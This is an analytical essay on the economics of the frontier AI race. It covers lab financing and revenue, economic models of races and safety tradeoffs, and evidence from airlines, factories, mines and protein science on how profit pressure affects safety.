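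The data since then suggest the opposite. OpenRouter handled about 31 trillion tokens a week in late May, according to Matsuoka, and 164 trillion a week in October, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some of that growth is work that moved from other services, so it overstates the growth of the whole market, but it shows little sign of economizing.

Matsuoka is right that data centre builders need revenue to recover their investment, and that growth in token use alone is not enough. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by about 17 percent a year. At that rate, if token use doubled in a year, revenue would rise by only 66 percent. If cheap open-weight models take most of the growth, data centres could be full and still fail to repay their cost. Matsuoka considers capacity due in 2028 and 2029 most at risk, because companies are committing to it now and it could arrive just as cheaper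 models lower prices.

### How the sums push labs onward

A lab that has signed a contract for computing capacity wants to use all of it. Suppose it owes $10 billion a year for chips, but its customers use only 70 percent of that capacity. Selling the remaining 30 percent at half price still adds to its profit, because it has to pay for the chips anyway. The lab therefore has a reason to cut prices and release new versions that attract more use, as does any rival with idle chips.

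Labs use unsold computing for research, so a shortage of customers can also speed up development for a while, even though it leaves the labs poorer.

Labs raise money on their prospects, which depend heavily on how their models compare with rivals' models. Amodei told Patel that a lab without revenue could not attract investment or sign contracts for the next year's computing. When Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May, it cited run-rate revenue of more than $47 billion and listed more computing among the uses of the money. A leading model brings in revenue, which attracts the capital and computing for the next leading model. A lab that falls behind can lose revenue and then the funding it needs to catch up, though one weak period doesn't seem to be enough to start this decline. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate of Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by only about 4 percent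 on news of its slower third-quarter growth.

Some of the capital comes from companies that sell computing to the labs. Amazon holds a large stake in Anthropic and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. It has also offered a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In June 2026, the newsletter Augment Pulse reported that investors were preparing a debt deal of about $36 billion. A company created for the purpose would borrow the money, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, would cover part of the senior lenders' loss if the chips were worth less than expected at the end of the lease.

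Critics call this circular finance, because a supplier's investment can return to it as sales. If a cloud company puts $10 billion into a lab and the lab spends it on that company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue even though no outside customer has paid. This appears to be a limited part of Anthropic's business, since Amazon's $8.0 billion of notes and $5.0 billion option come to about 12 percent of the $110.0 billion Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Most of the rest has to come from customers or other investors.

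The arrangement still affects the race, because a supplier with a stake in a lab gains from the lab's purchases as well as its profits, and so has less reason than an ordinary shareholder to ask for restraint. The arrangement also links the companies' finances, so if Anthropic couldn't pay, Amazon would at once lose a customer, part of its investment and the expected income from data centres it had built.

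A stock market listing adds pressure from shareholders. PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required Anthropic to earn $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. On its first day of trading, the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News, and its closing price implies a valuation of roughly $1.7 trillion. If the required revenue rises in proportion, Anthropic would need $600 billion to $790 billion in 2030, or growth of about 75 to 90 percent a year until then. Justifying that price would therefore take much faster growth than the roughly 40 percent that the signed computing contracts require, so a quarter that satisfied Anthropic's suppliers could badly disappoint its shareholders.

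Disappointed shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board, and the law requires Anthropic to weigh its public purpose against shareholders' returns. The holders of its non-voting shares are mainly business partners, so suppliers that invested can't easily vote for faster growth either.

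The share price can still influence managers whose jobs are safe. Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock, and a falling price makes it harder to keep them. The company may also want to sell more shares if its commitments outgrow its revenue, and a low price would make that expensive. This pressure is indirect, and Anthropic can resist it for longer than a company with ordinary voting rules and less cash.

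### Whether poor returns would slow the race

If models fail to repay their cost, investors may eventually stop funding new ones. Stand-alone labs would then have to limit development to what their customers could fund. OpenAI would face this limit sooner than Anthropic, since it was still losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders would also become more careful, and cloud companies would cancel data centres they had not started building. On this view, bad unit economics slow the race, and profitable models would speed it up by giving every lab more to spend.

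The argument is right about the long run, because nobody can finance losses that grow forever. But financial limits would take a long time to slow the labs down. Anthropic has enough money to pay its bills for years, and the chips that labs and cloud companies have already ordered will arrive even if investors lose confidence. If an owner of data centres failed, its creditors would presumably rent or sell the capacity cheaply, and the surviving labs could train larger models for the same money. Integrated labs could also fund themselves from their parents' profits, so the race might have fewer competitors but continue at the same pace.

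A lab that is running out of money might rush to release its next model. If it can pay its debts only by overtaking its rivals, it could gain a lot by releasing early and would lose little more if the release failed. A lab with comfortable profits can more easily wait a month.

Funding showed little sign of running short at the end of 2026. Anthropic completed the largest share sale in history in November. Stan reports that American stock indexes fell to their lowest level in seven months that same week.

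## What economic models of races predict

Whether better returns would speed up the race depends on what a lab gains by being ahead and what it risks by hurrying. Economists have studied such contests since the 1970s, first for patents and more recently for AI. Their models are much simpler than any real lab, but that makes it easy to see which assumption each prediction depends on.

### Whether more rivals mean more research

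Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considered identical firms racing for one invention. Each firm pays a lump sum at the start, and a larger sum gives it a better chance of succeeding in any given year. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. When more firms enter, each one spends less because it is less likely to win. The invention still arrives sooner, since more firms are trying.

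Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption so that firms pay for research year by year and stop when one of them wins. Adding rivals then makes each firm spend more per year. Because a rival may soon win and end everyone's spending, a high yearly rate costs less in total, and a slow firm will probably get nothing.

An invented example shows both results. The prize is $10 billion and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. A lab that spends *x* billion dollars succeeds at a yearly rate of 0.2 × √*x*, so it must spend four times as much to double its rate.

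| | Two labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum: spending per lab | $1.21 billion | $0.86 billion |
| Lump sum: average wait for the invention | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Running cost: spending per lab per year | $0.59 billion | $0.77 billion |
| Running cost: average wait for the invention | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |

The two theories are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, the invention arrives sooner when there are more rivals. In the running-cost case, each lab also spends faster but for a shorter time, so its expected total spending falls from about $1.4 billion to $1.0 billion.

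Lee and Wilde's assumption fits most of what the labs do. Zhang and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing in 2025 as on the final training runs of the models they released that year. Most research is therefore a continuing expense that a lab can raise or lower during the race. Loury's assumption better describes a compute commitment that the lab can't cancel, which costs the same however the race goes.

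The race between labs has no end, so neither theory fits it in that respect. The developer with the highest weekly revenue on OpenRouter changed eleven times in a little over two years. When a rival releases a better model, a lab starts work on its next one, whereas the firms in Lee and Wilde's theory stop paying for research once a rival wins.

Both theories also take the size of the prize as given. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton studied what happens when the market grows. If the cost of entering is fixed, a larger market has room for more firms. But if firms can win customers by spending more on quality before they sell anything, the leaders spend more as the market grows, and everyone else has to match them. Sutton called these costs endogenous because firms choose them.

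Suppose labs share $10 billion of gross profit equally and each must spend $2 billion on development. The market can support five labs. If gross profit rises to $100 billion and development still costs each lab $2 billion, the market can support fifty. But if customers abandon any model that isn't close to the best, the original five labs can end up spending $20 billion each on development, with no more profit left after that spending than before.

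The AI market looks like the second case. On OpenRouter, a modest lead in capability brings a much larger share of sales, as Sutton's argument requires. Use of the marketplace grew enormously, yet only three developers held more than 5 percent of paid revenue throughout the last year of Zhang and colleagues' archived data. Shortages of chips and capital could also have kept the number low. Still, if Sutton's account is right, the labs will put much of their revenue growth into larger development budgets, and it won't leave them with profits or time to spare.

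### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the possibility of a disaster, which patent-race models leave out. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

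A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the team's "enmity" towards the others. At *e* = 1, losing to a team that wins safely is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and μ and *e* both equal 1. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so this adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. The team also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so each team has an incentive to cut safety.

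They stop when the gain equals the cost. The gain from a small cut is proportional to *se*/μ, and the cost to 1/2, so

*s* = μ / (2*e*) = 0.5

Each team still wins half the time, but there is now a 50 percent chance of disaster, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25. Both have given up safety without gaining any advantage. The formulas in the paper give the chance of disaster in other cases:

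| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A higher μ makes the race safer because skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. More teams usually make it more dangerous. Knowledge of capabilities also adds danger, because a team has more reason to cut safety if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

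For companies, enmity depends mostly on money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if coming first isn't a large advantage. A lab that can make good profits in second place therefore has a low *e*. Safety depends on how unequally profits are divided, so a rich industry can be either safer or more dangerous than a poor one.

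The assumption that everyone chooses a level of safety once, in advance, is a serious limitation, because real labs see how the race is going and adjust. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Companies with boards and lawyers may behave differently from people playing a game, but the result suggests that a lab's safety choices depend on its position in the race as well as the size of the prize.

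### A prize for the leader and a danger for everyone

A disaster could also destroy the business of a lab that did not cause it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this risk in a model of a race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A slower pace gives safety research more time, but a lab that finishes late is less likely to win the commercial prize.

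A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total danger by more than a certain amount. For *N* identical labs, Gan shows that this threshold is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total that the labs together stand to gain. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the threshold is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule set one pace for all three labs, the threshold would be 0.25 percent a month.

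The gap has two causes. A disaster would destroy all three labs' businesses, but each lab counts only its own loss, which turns *r* into 3*r*. The much larger second term comes from business stealing, the part of a firm's gain from a better product that comes out of its rivals' profits. A head start is worth a lot to the lab that has it, but it takes the prize from another lab, so the three together gain nothing.

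| | Months to the finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs, head start counts half as much | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 | 6% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing labs would move at that speed. The importance of the prize is therefore partly an assumption of the model. Gan estimates that 65 percent of the extra danger comes from the contest, but this share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. If that chance is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race.

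The formula is more useful than the table because it shows which changes would slow the labs down. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, since its rivals slow only part of the way. Publishing every research finding immediately would slow all the labs to the common-rule pace, because none could get ahead. Real open-source releases are delayed and leave out some of the research, so they would slow the labs less.

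In Gan's model, each lab picks one pace and keeps to it, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can respond to each other at every moment. Safety research advances steadily at speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

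The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs. Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Above (1 − *g*)α, racing can't be permanent, because a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, both racing and a safe pace are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

If β rises to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25 while the upper one stays at 1. When labs mostly take profit from each other, they gain little by advancing together, so they can sustain a safe pace at a lower level of danger. But racing also remains stable over the same range, and one lab can't bring about the safe pace by slowing down alone.

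In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent, and when the danger is high enough, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, similarly told an interviewer in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or trust each other too little, both may continue until disaster. Faster monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can first make things worse, because each firm waits to see the other stop.

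This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger because the information is used differently. Their teams learn how strong a rival is and then make a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is holding back and can respond by doing the same. Labs can also respond to each other in this way, so monitoring is probably more useful to them than secrecy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, keeping new models internal until release also makes a safe pace harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

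### How often to release, and in what steps

Customers see only the models a lab releases, so the timing of releases is a separate decision from the pace of research. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a lab's internal capability improves steadily, and each release has a fixed cost for evaluation, safety work and preparing to serve the model. The value of a release is the extra profit it would bring from then on, minus that cost. The lab waits while this value grows faster than the lab's discount rate, and releases when growth slows to that rate.

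Suppose a release is worth $10 billion after costs, and that value is rising by $1 billion a year, or 10 percent. A lab with a discount rate of 10 percent releases now, because waiting gains it nothing. If the release costs $2 billion more, it is worth $8 billion after costs. Its value still rises by $1 billion a year, but that is now 12.5 percent, so the lab waits. More expensive releases therefore come less often and in larger steps.

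That version leaves out rivals' reactions. Zhang and colleagues also simulated two labs that decide every month whether to release a model. When a release costs 0.6 percent of the market's annual revenue, each lab releases four times a year, in steps of about 0.27 capability units. At 4 percent, each releases 1.5 times a year, in steps of about 0.7 units. For costs between 1 and 3 percent, they found no stable pattern.

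A rule that made safety testing much more expensive could therefore lead labs to release models less often, with a larger improvement each time. Whether that is safer depends on the testing. Evaluators would have more time to examine each model, but they would have to judge one that differs more from anything the public has used.

The same demand estimates show why labs want to jump ahead. If three leading labs each hold 27 percent of the market, one that moves 0.3 units ahead raises its share to 46 percent, and one that falls 0.3 units behind drops to 14 percent. At the frontier's recent pace, 0.3 units is about three and a half months of progress. A lab gains 19 percentage points by moving ahead and loses 13 by falling behind, so labs that take turns in front hold more of the market on average than labs that stay level.

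### Too little investment, unless harm counts

In Loury's theory, each firm spends more than would be best for the firms together, because it ignores the losses its success causes its rivals. But Loury set aside the possibility that customers get more value from a product than they pay for it. Zhang and colleagues compare rivals' losses with customers' gains for AI models sold to companies and programmers who build applications.

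Suppose one of the three labs improves its model slightly. It draws customers from the other 73 percent of the market in proportion to their size. Rival labs hold 54 percentage points of that and lose profit. The remaining 19 points belong mostly to open-weight, free and small models, from which the three labs earn nothing. If labs set their prices to maximise their own profit, the ratio of business stealing to the benefit that application developers receive without paying for it is

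(1 − 0.19 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.54 / 0.73 = 0.74

The benefit that labs aren't paid for is larger, so they invest too little in capability. But the shortfall is small, since society would value a slight improvement only 17 percent more than the lab does.

The sign of this result is fairly robust given its assumptions. The ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89 across gross margins of 40 to 80 percent and other estimates of how buyers respond to price. The calculation holds rivals' investment plans fixed, but in the simulation of two labs, a planner who counted both profits and application developers' benefits would also release more often than the competing labs do.

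That planner doesn't count accidents, misuse or any other harm to outsiders. For every $100 million of benefit that application developers get without paying for it, an improvement takes $74 million from rivals, leaving others with a net benefit of $26 million. If the improvement also does $30 million of uncounted harm, others bear a net cost of $4 million, and the labs are investing too much. Any uncounted harm above about a quarter of the developers' unpaid benefit reverses the conclusion.

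Higher margins leave less room for harm, because a rival loses more profit with each customer taken from it. With the most price-sensitive buyers Zhang and colleagues consider, a gross margin of 85 percent, like Anthropic's, would raise the ratio to 0.94, so harm worth only 6 percent of the unpaid benefit would be enough.

The calculation also omits the benefits to users, who may gain more from the applications than they pay, and to other labs, which learn from published research. Including these benefits would raise the amount of harm needed to reverse the result. Nobody has measured the harm or the extra benefits for a slightly better model, so the figure of 0.74 isn't enough to determine whether the race is too fast. It does show that a moderate amount of harm could reverse a conclusion in favour of faster investment.

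### The price of delay

The demand estimates can also give a rough price for waiting. Suppose a lab finishes a model and holds it back for *d* days without changing it, perhaps for more safety tests. Rivals keep improving, so the model enters the market in a weaker position. If its share decays at a rate of δ log points a year, the proportion of revenue it loses is

1 − exp(−δ × *d* / 365)

For a single version facing rivals that keep pace with the frontier, δ is 2.78. For four weeks, the exponent is 2.78 × 28/365 = 0.213. Since exp(−0.213) is 0.81, the lab loses 19 percent of the model's revenue.

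| Who waits | δ | Four weeks | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model version | 2.78 | 19% | 50% |
| One lab, with everything it sells | 2.07 | 15% | 40% |
| All labs with closed models | 0.53 | 4% | 12% |

If all the closed labs wait together, only open-weight models gain on them, and each lab loses about four-fifths less revenue than it would by waiting alone. A four-week test that would cost one lab a fifth of its model's revenue would cost each lab only a twenty-fifth if they all ran it. This is the clearest commercial argument for a common rule. The saving would be smaller if the rule left out a strong closed lab, such as one in another country.

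These figures are illustrative, and several of their assumptions probably make waiting look too expensive. The calculation assumes the model's capability stays fixed during the delay, but a lab could keep improving it, or at least keep working on its successor. The lab's older model also keeps selling in the meantime, and some of the new model's revenue would have come from customers of the old one.

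The decay rates come from OpenRouter, where switching is unusually easy. If its customers leave at a quarter of that speed, a lab that delays a model alone loses about 5 percent by waiting four weeks and 16 percent by waiting 90 days. At the full OpenRouter rates, market growth of 4.5-fold a year reduces the losses to about 9 and 27 percent, because the delayed model sells to more customers. This correction doesn't apply to a joint delay, because better models cause much of the growth, and a joint delay would delay all of them.

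However, a missed release could cost a lab more than one model's revenue if customers then build their systems around a rival's model. The formula also gives every week equal weight, although four weeks probably matter much more when a rival is about to release something similar.

### What margins do to the race

Higher margins could lead a lab to speed up or slow down. They increase what it gains by getting ahead and the money it loses by waiting, but they also give it profits it can use to pay for safety work or a delay.

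The invented model from the start, with $2 billion of revenue and a development cost of $1 billion, shows both effects. The table gives its lifecycle profit in billions of dollars, with and without a four-week delay:

| Gross margin | No delay | Waits alone | Cost of waiting alone | All closed labs wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| 60% | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
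| 80% | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The delay costs twice as much at the highest margin as at the lowest, which is a reason to expect profitable labs to hurry. But only the model with the highest margin still makes money if its lab waits and rivals do not. At a 60 percent margin, the delay eliminates the entire profit.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, making profits ten times as high at every level of capability wouldn't move either cutoff. All that matters is how fast profit rises as a firm pulls ahead. Gan's threshold likewise stays at 8.3 percent a month if the leader's prize and every lab's ordinary business both double in value. If only the prize doubles, the threshold rises to 10.8 percent and the labs go faster. If only the ordinary business doubles, it falls to 5.8 percent, because each lab has more to lose from a catastrophe.

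So the effect of a high margin on the race depends on where the margin comes from. Cheaper chips that help every lab would mostly raise the value of the ordinary business, while a high price that customers pay only for the best model would raise the prize for leading. The estimate that a lead of a few months can lift a lab's share from 27 to 46 percent suggests that profits rise steeply with a lead, at least among buyers who switch easily.

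Labs can also profit directly from safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on a model bear some of the cost when it fails, so they pay more for a safer one. Competition among those companies generally leads the lab to invest more in safety. This incentive applies to failures that customers notice and lose money on, such as an agent deleting their files. It gives a lab much less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't customers.

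None of these race models includes a lab that runs out of money, although the argument about thin margins depends on that possibility. A lab with patient investors can afford to wait even if its models lose money, but one with large payments due may feel unable to wait despite a good margin. Labs' behaviour could show whether the prize or the ability to afford a delay matters more. If the prize does, a lab would shorten its testing as its margins rise, whereas if affordability does, it would cut testing when money is short and restore it when profits return.

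## Evidence from other industries on profits, competition and safety

Nobody has run a controlled study of how profits or rivalry affect safety at AI labs. Economists have studied both questions in older industries, where airlines, factories and laboratories have decades of records of what went wrong. These records help show whether firms with more money take more care or hurry because they lose more by waiting.

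### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's operating margin, before interest and tax, with its accidents in the following year. Using the earlier year's margin kept the cost of a crash from distorting the profit figure. Rose also adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and year-to-year changes that affected all airlines.

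An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 15 percent fewer accidents to very slightly more. But the link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, so good managers producing both profits and safety are probably not the whole explanation.

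Most of the effect came from smaller airlines. Among those with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect among the six largest. One possible reason is that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, watches the largest airlines more closely. Another is that large airlines can more easily borrow or use reserves in a bad year.

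The implications for AI depend on which explanation is right. If access to money protected the large airlines, it may also protect safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise very large sums. If inspection protected them, the labs are more like the small airlines, because no US agency inspects AI labs the way the FAA inspects airlines.

Airlines also have commercial reasons to be careful that are much weaker for AI labs. After a crash, insurers can raise premiums, passengers can choose another airline, and crews can ask for higher pay. Investigators count every serious accident, so a decline in safety eventually becomes visible. A lab could neglect a dangerous flaw for years without an accident, and the first accident might be a catastrophe. Rose's result is therefore a better guide to everyday failures than to the disasters in economists' models of AI races.

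Airlines faced more competition after the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. Nine of the airlines in Rose's sample began scheduled interstate flights after that, but Rose found no rise in accident risk. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force throughout, which probably helps explain this. Firms can evidently compete hard on price without becoming less safe, at least when a regulator sets a minimum standard.

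### Debt, cash and injuries at work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used a much larger sample of 43,721 yearly injury records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the next year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5 percent higher.

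Bad management could cause both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. They compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and scaled the results to a large change in yearly cash flow, equal to 14.6 percent of a company's assets.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Estimated effect on injuries |
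|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits | Owners could bring cash home cheaply | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Owners had a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil companies | 8.4% fewer when cash flow rose |

The changes before scaling were much smaller. Injuries fell by about 2.4 percent after the tax holiday and rose by about 2.8 percent in the crisis. Each comparison also has weaknesses. The oil result depends on only 19 affected companies, and the two groups of workplaces already differed before the crisis. Still, it seems unlikely that a single hidden cause produced the same pattern in three unrelated events.

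An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that it used a small sample and counted violations found by inspectors. A company short of money might cut training or supervision, which can cause injuries without breaking a rule.

Spending on safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. This applies well to AI, where a lab may never learn whether an extra month of testing prevented anything. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each additional injury costs a company's owners $99,000, through higher wages, lost production and other expenses. Companies short of cash seem to neglect safety even though they pay for much of the harm. A lab that expected to pay for little of the harm it caused outsiders would have even less reason to protect its safety budget.

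Profitable companies can still neglect safety, however. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, when BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

### Why a boom can be dangerous

Metal mining provides a closer test of the competing predictions about margins. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied how US mines responded to changes in world metal prices in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*. Injuries and safety violations increased substantially when the price of a mine's metal rose, but injuries fell when a mine got more cash without its output becoming more valuable.

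Suppose a mine sells $100,000 of ore a day and spends $60,000 a day on running costs that it can avoid by stopping. A day's pause for repairs costs it $40,000 of profit. If the ore price rises by half, the same pause costs $90,000. The mine can afford the repairs more easily, but it has a stronger reason to put them off. Charles and colleagues found that the incentive to delay generally had the larger effect.

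This can be partly reconciled with the airline and factory results. Rose adjusted for yearly changes that affected every airline, and Cohn and Wardlaw did the same for each industry, so both studies measured what happens when one company has more money than others in the same market. A metal price boom, by contrast, makes every hour of work more valuable at every affected mine. The non-oil workplaces in Cohn and Wardlaw's study became safer when an oil boom brought them cash without changing the value of their own products.

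AI labs in 2026 were mostly in a similar position to the mines. Computing was scarce, so a chip used for safety tests could have earned unusually high revenue elsewhere. In such a market, high margins are accompanied by a strong incentive to hurry. Money from investors, or from a parent company's advertising business, is closer to the extra cash that made mines safer, as long as the lab doesn't have to win a race to get it.

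The comparison with mining has limits. Miners get hurt when they work faster or longer, whereas the main harm from a rushed AI model may come after its release and fall on people who have never dealt with the lab. Mines also face inspectors and injury claims, yet injuries still rose during booms.

### Close to an earnings target

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined the pressure on companies to meet stock analysts' forecasts of their profit per share. Missing a forecast by even a cent can make the share price fall sharply. Caskey and Ozel looked at companies that met the forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents, because earlier research had found that such companies are especially likely to have adjusted their spending or accounts to reach it.

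They matched these results with more than 35,000 yearly injury records from workplaces owned by 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. About 1 in 24 employees had a recorded injury at companies that just met their forecasts, compared with 1 in 27 elsewhere. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 percent in a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Among the companies that just met forecasts, injuries were more frequent where output per worker had risen and where discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, had fallen.

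The companies weren't assigned their targets at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. But BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a similar finding from Madsen's research on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target, and 7 percent less likely for each 10 percent deviation in either direction. A company near its target can reach it with a small saving, such as cutting a training course, while a company far below its target gains little from the same cut. Madsen's result partly conflicts with Rose's, which implies that an airline far below its target should be less safe.

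This suggests that specific deadlines may be more dangerous for labs than low profits in general. A lab could face such a deadline when it is about to report results to new shareholders, or when a rival's launch is a week away.

Later work by Cohn, Wardlaw and Nestoriak, reported in UCLA Anderson Review, found that workplaces became safer in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies. Buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier study suggests should make workplaces less safe. The buyers are under heavy pressure to make a profit, but the companies no longer have quarterly forecasts to meet, and the buyers plan to sell them to someone who will examine their safety records.

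Caskey and Ozel also found that earnings pressure had a weaker effect where injuries cost a company more: in heavily unionised industries, in states with expensive injury insurance, and at firms that depended on government contracts, since governments may reject bidders with poor safety records. Liability, insurance and demanding customers could similarly reduce the effect of earnings pressure on AI safety, although customers have little reason to penalise harm to strangers.

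Pollution is a better comparison for that kind of harm. A 2022 study described in UCLA Anderson Review found that US companies released 15 percent more toxic material when they just met earnings forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin. The people living nearby had no contract with the company and often no easy way to trace the harm to it. But factories release measurable amounts of known chemicals, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of the risk that a new AI model adds.

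### Racing to publish protein structures

Unlike these studies, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) isolates the wish to be first. It studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores how well each structure was determined, using measures that don't depend on the protein's importance.

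Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein before starting work to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Teams were about 60 percent more likely to race each other to the promising structures. Scientists finished these about two and a half months sooner, in a process that usually took 1.8 years, but they worked less carefully, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

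Hill and Stein found that adjusting for protein size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only a tenth, which suggests that the gap doesn't exist mainly because important proteins are harder to study. The gap also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist.

The most useful comparison is with structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about publishing first, and only about a fifth of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than four-fifths of other scientists'. They deposited 4,219 of the roughly 20,000 structures in the sample. As a protein's importance rose, quality fell less in their structures than in other scientists'. If important structures were lower in quality only because they were harder to map, quality should have fallen equally in both groups.

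Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how much competition they were told to expect. Those who expected more competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. People may not act as they plan in a survey, but the result agrees with the archive data.

The reward for coming first doesn't have to be very large to have this effect. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, although the winners received more attention. An AI lab that falls a few months behind may lose far more than these teams did.

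Other scientists later redid many of the rushed structures, and the archive recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. AI labs can also fix many faults after release, so rushing will often lead to waste and inconvenience. But some harm is irreversible, and labs can't fix copies of an open model's weights that people have already downloaded.

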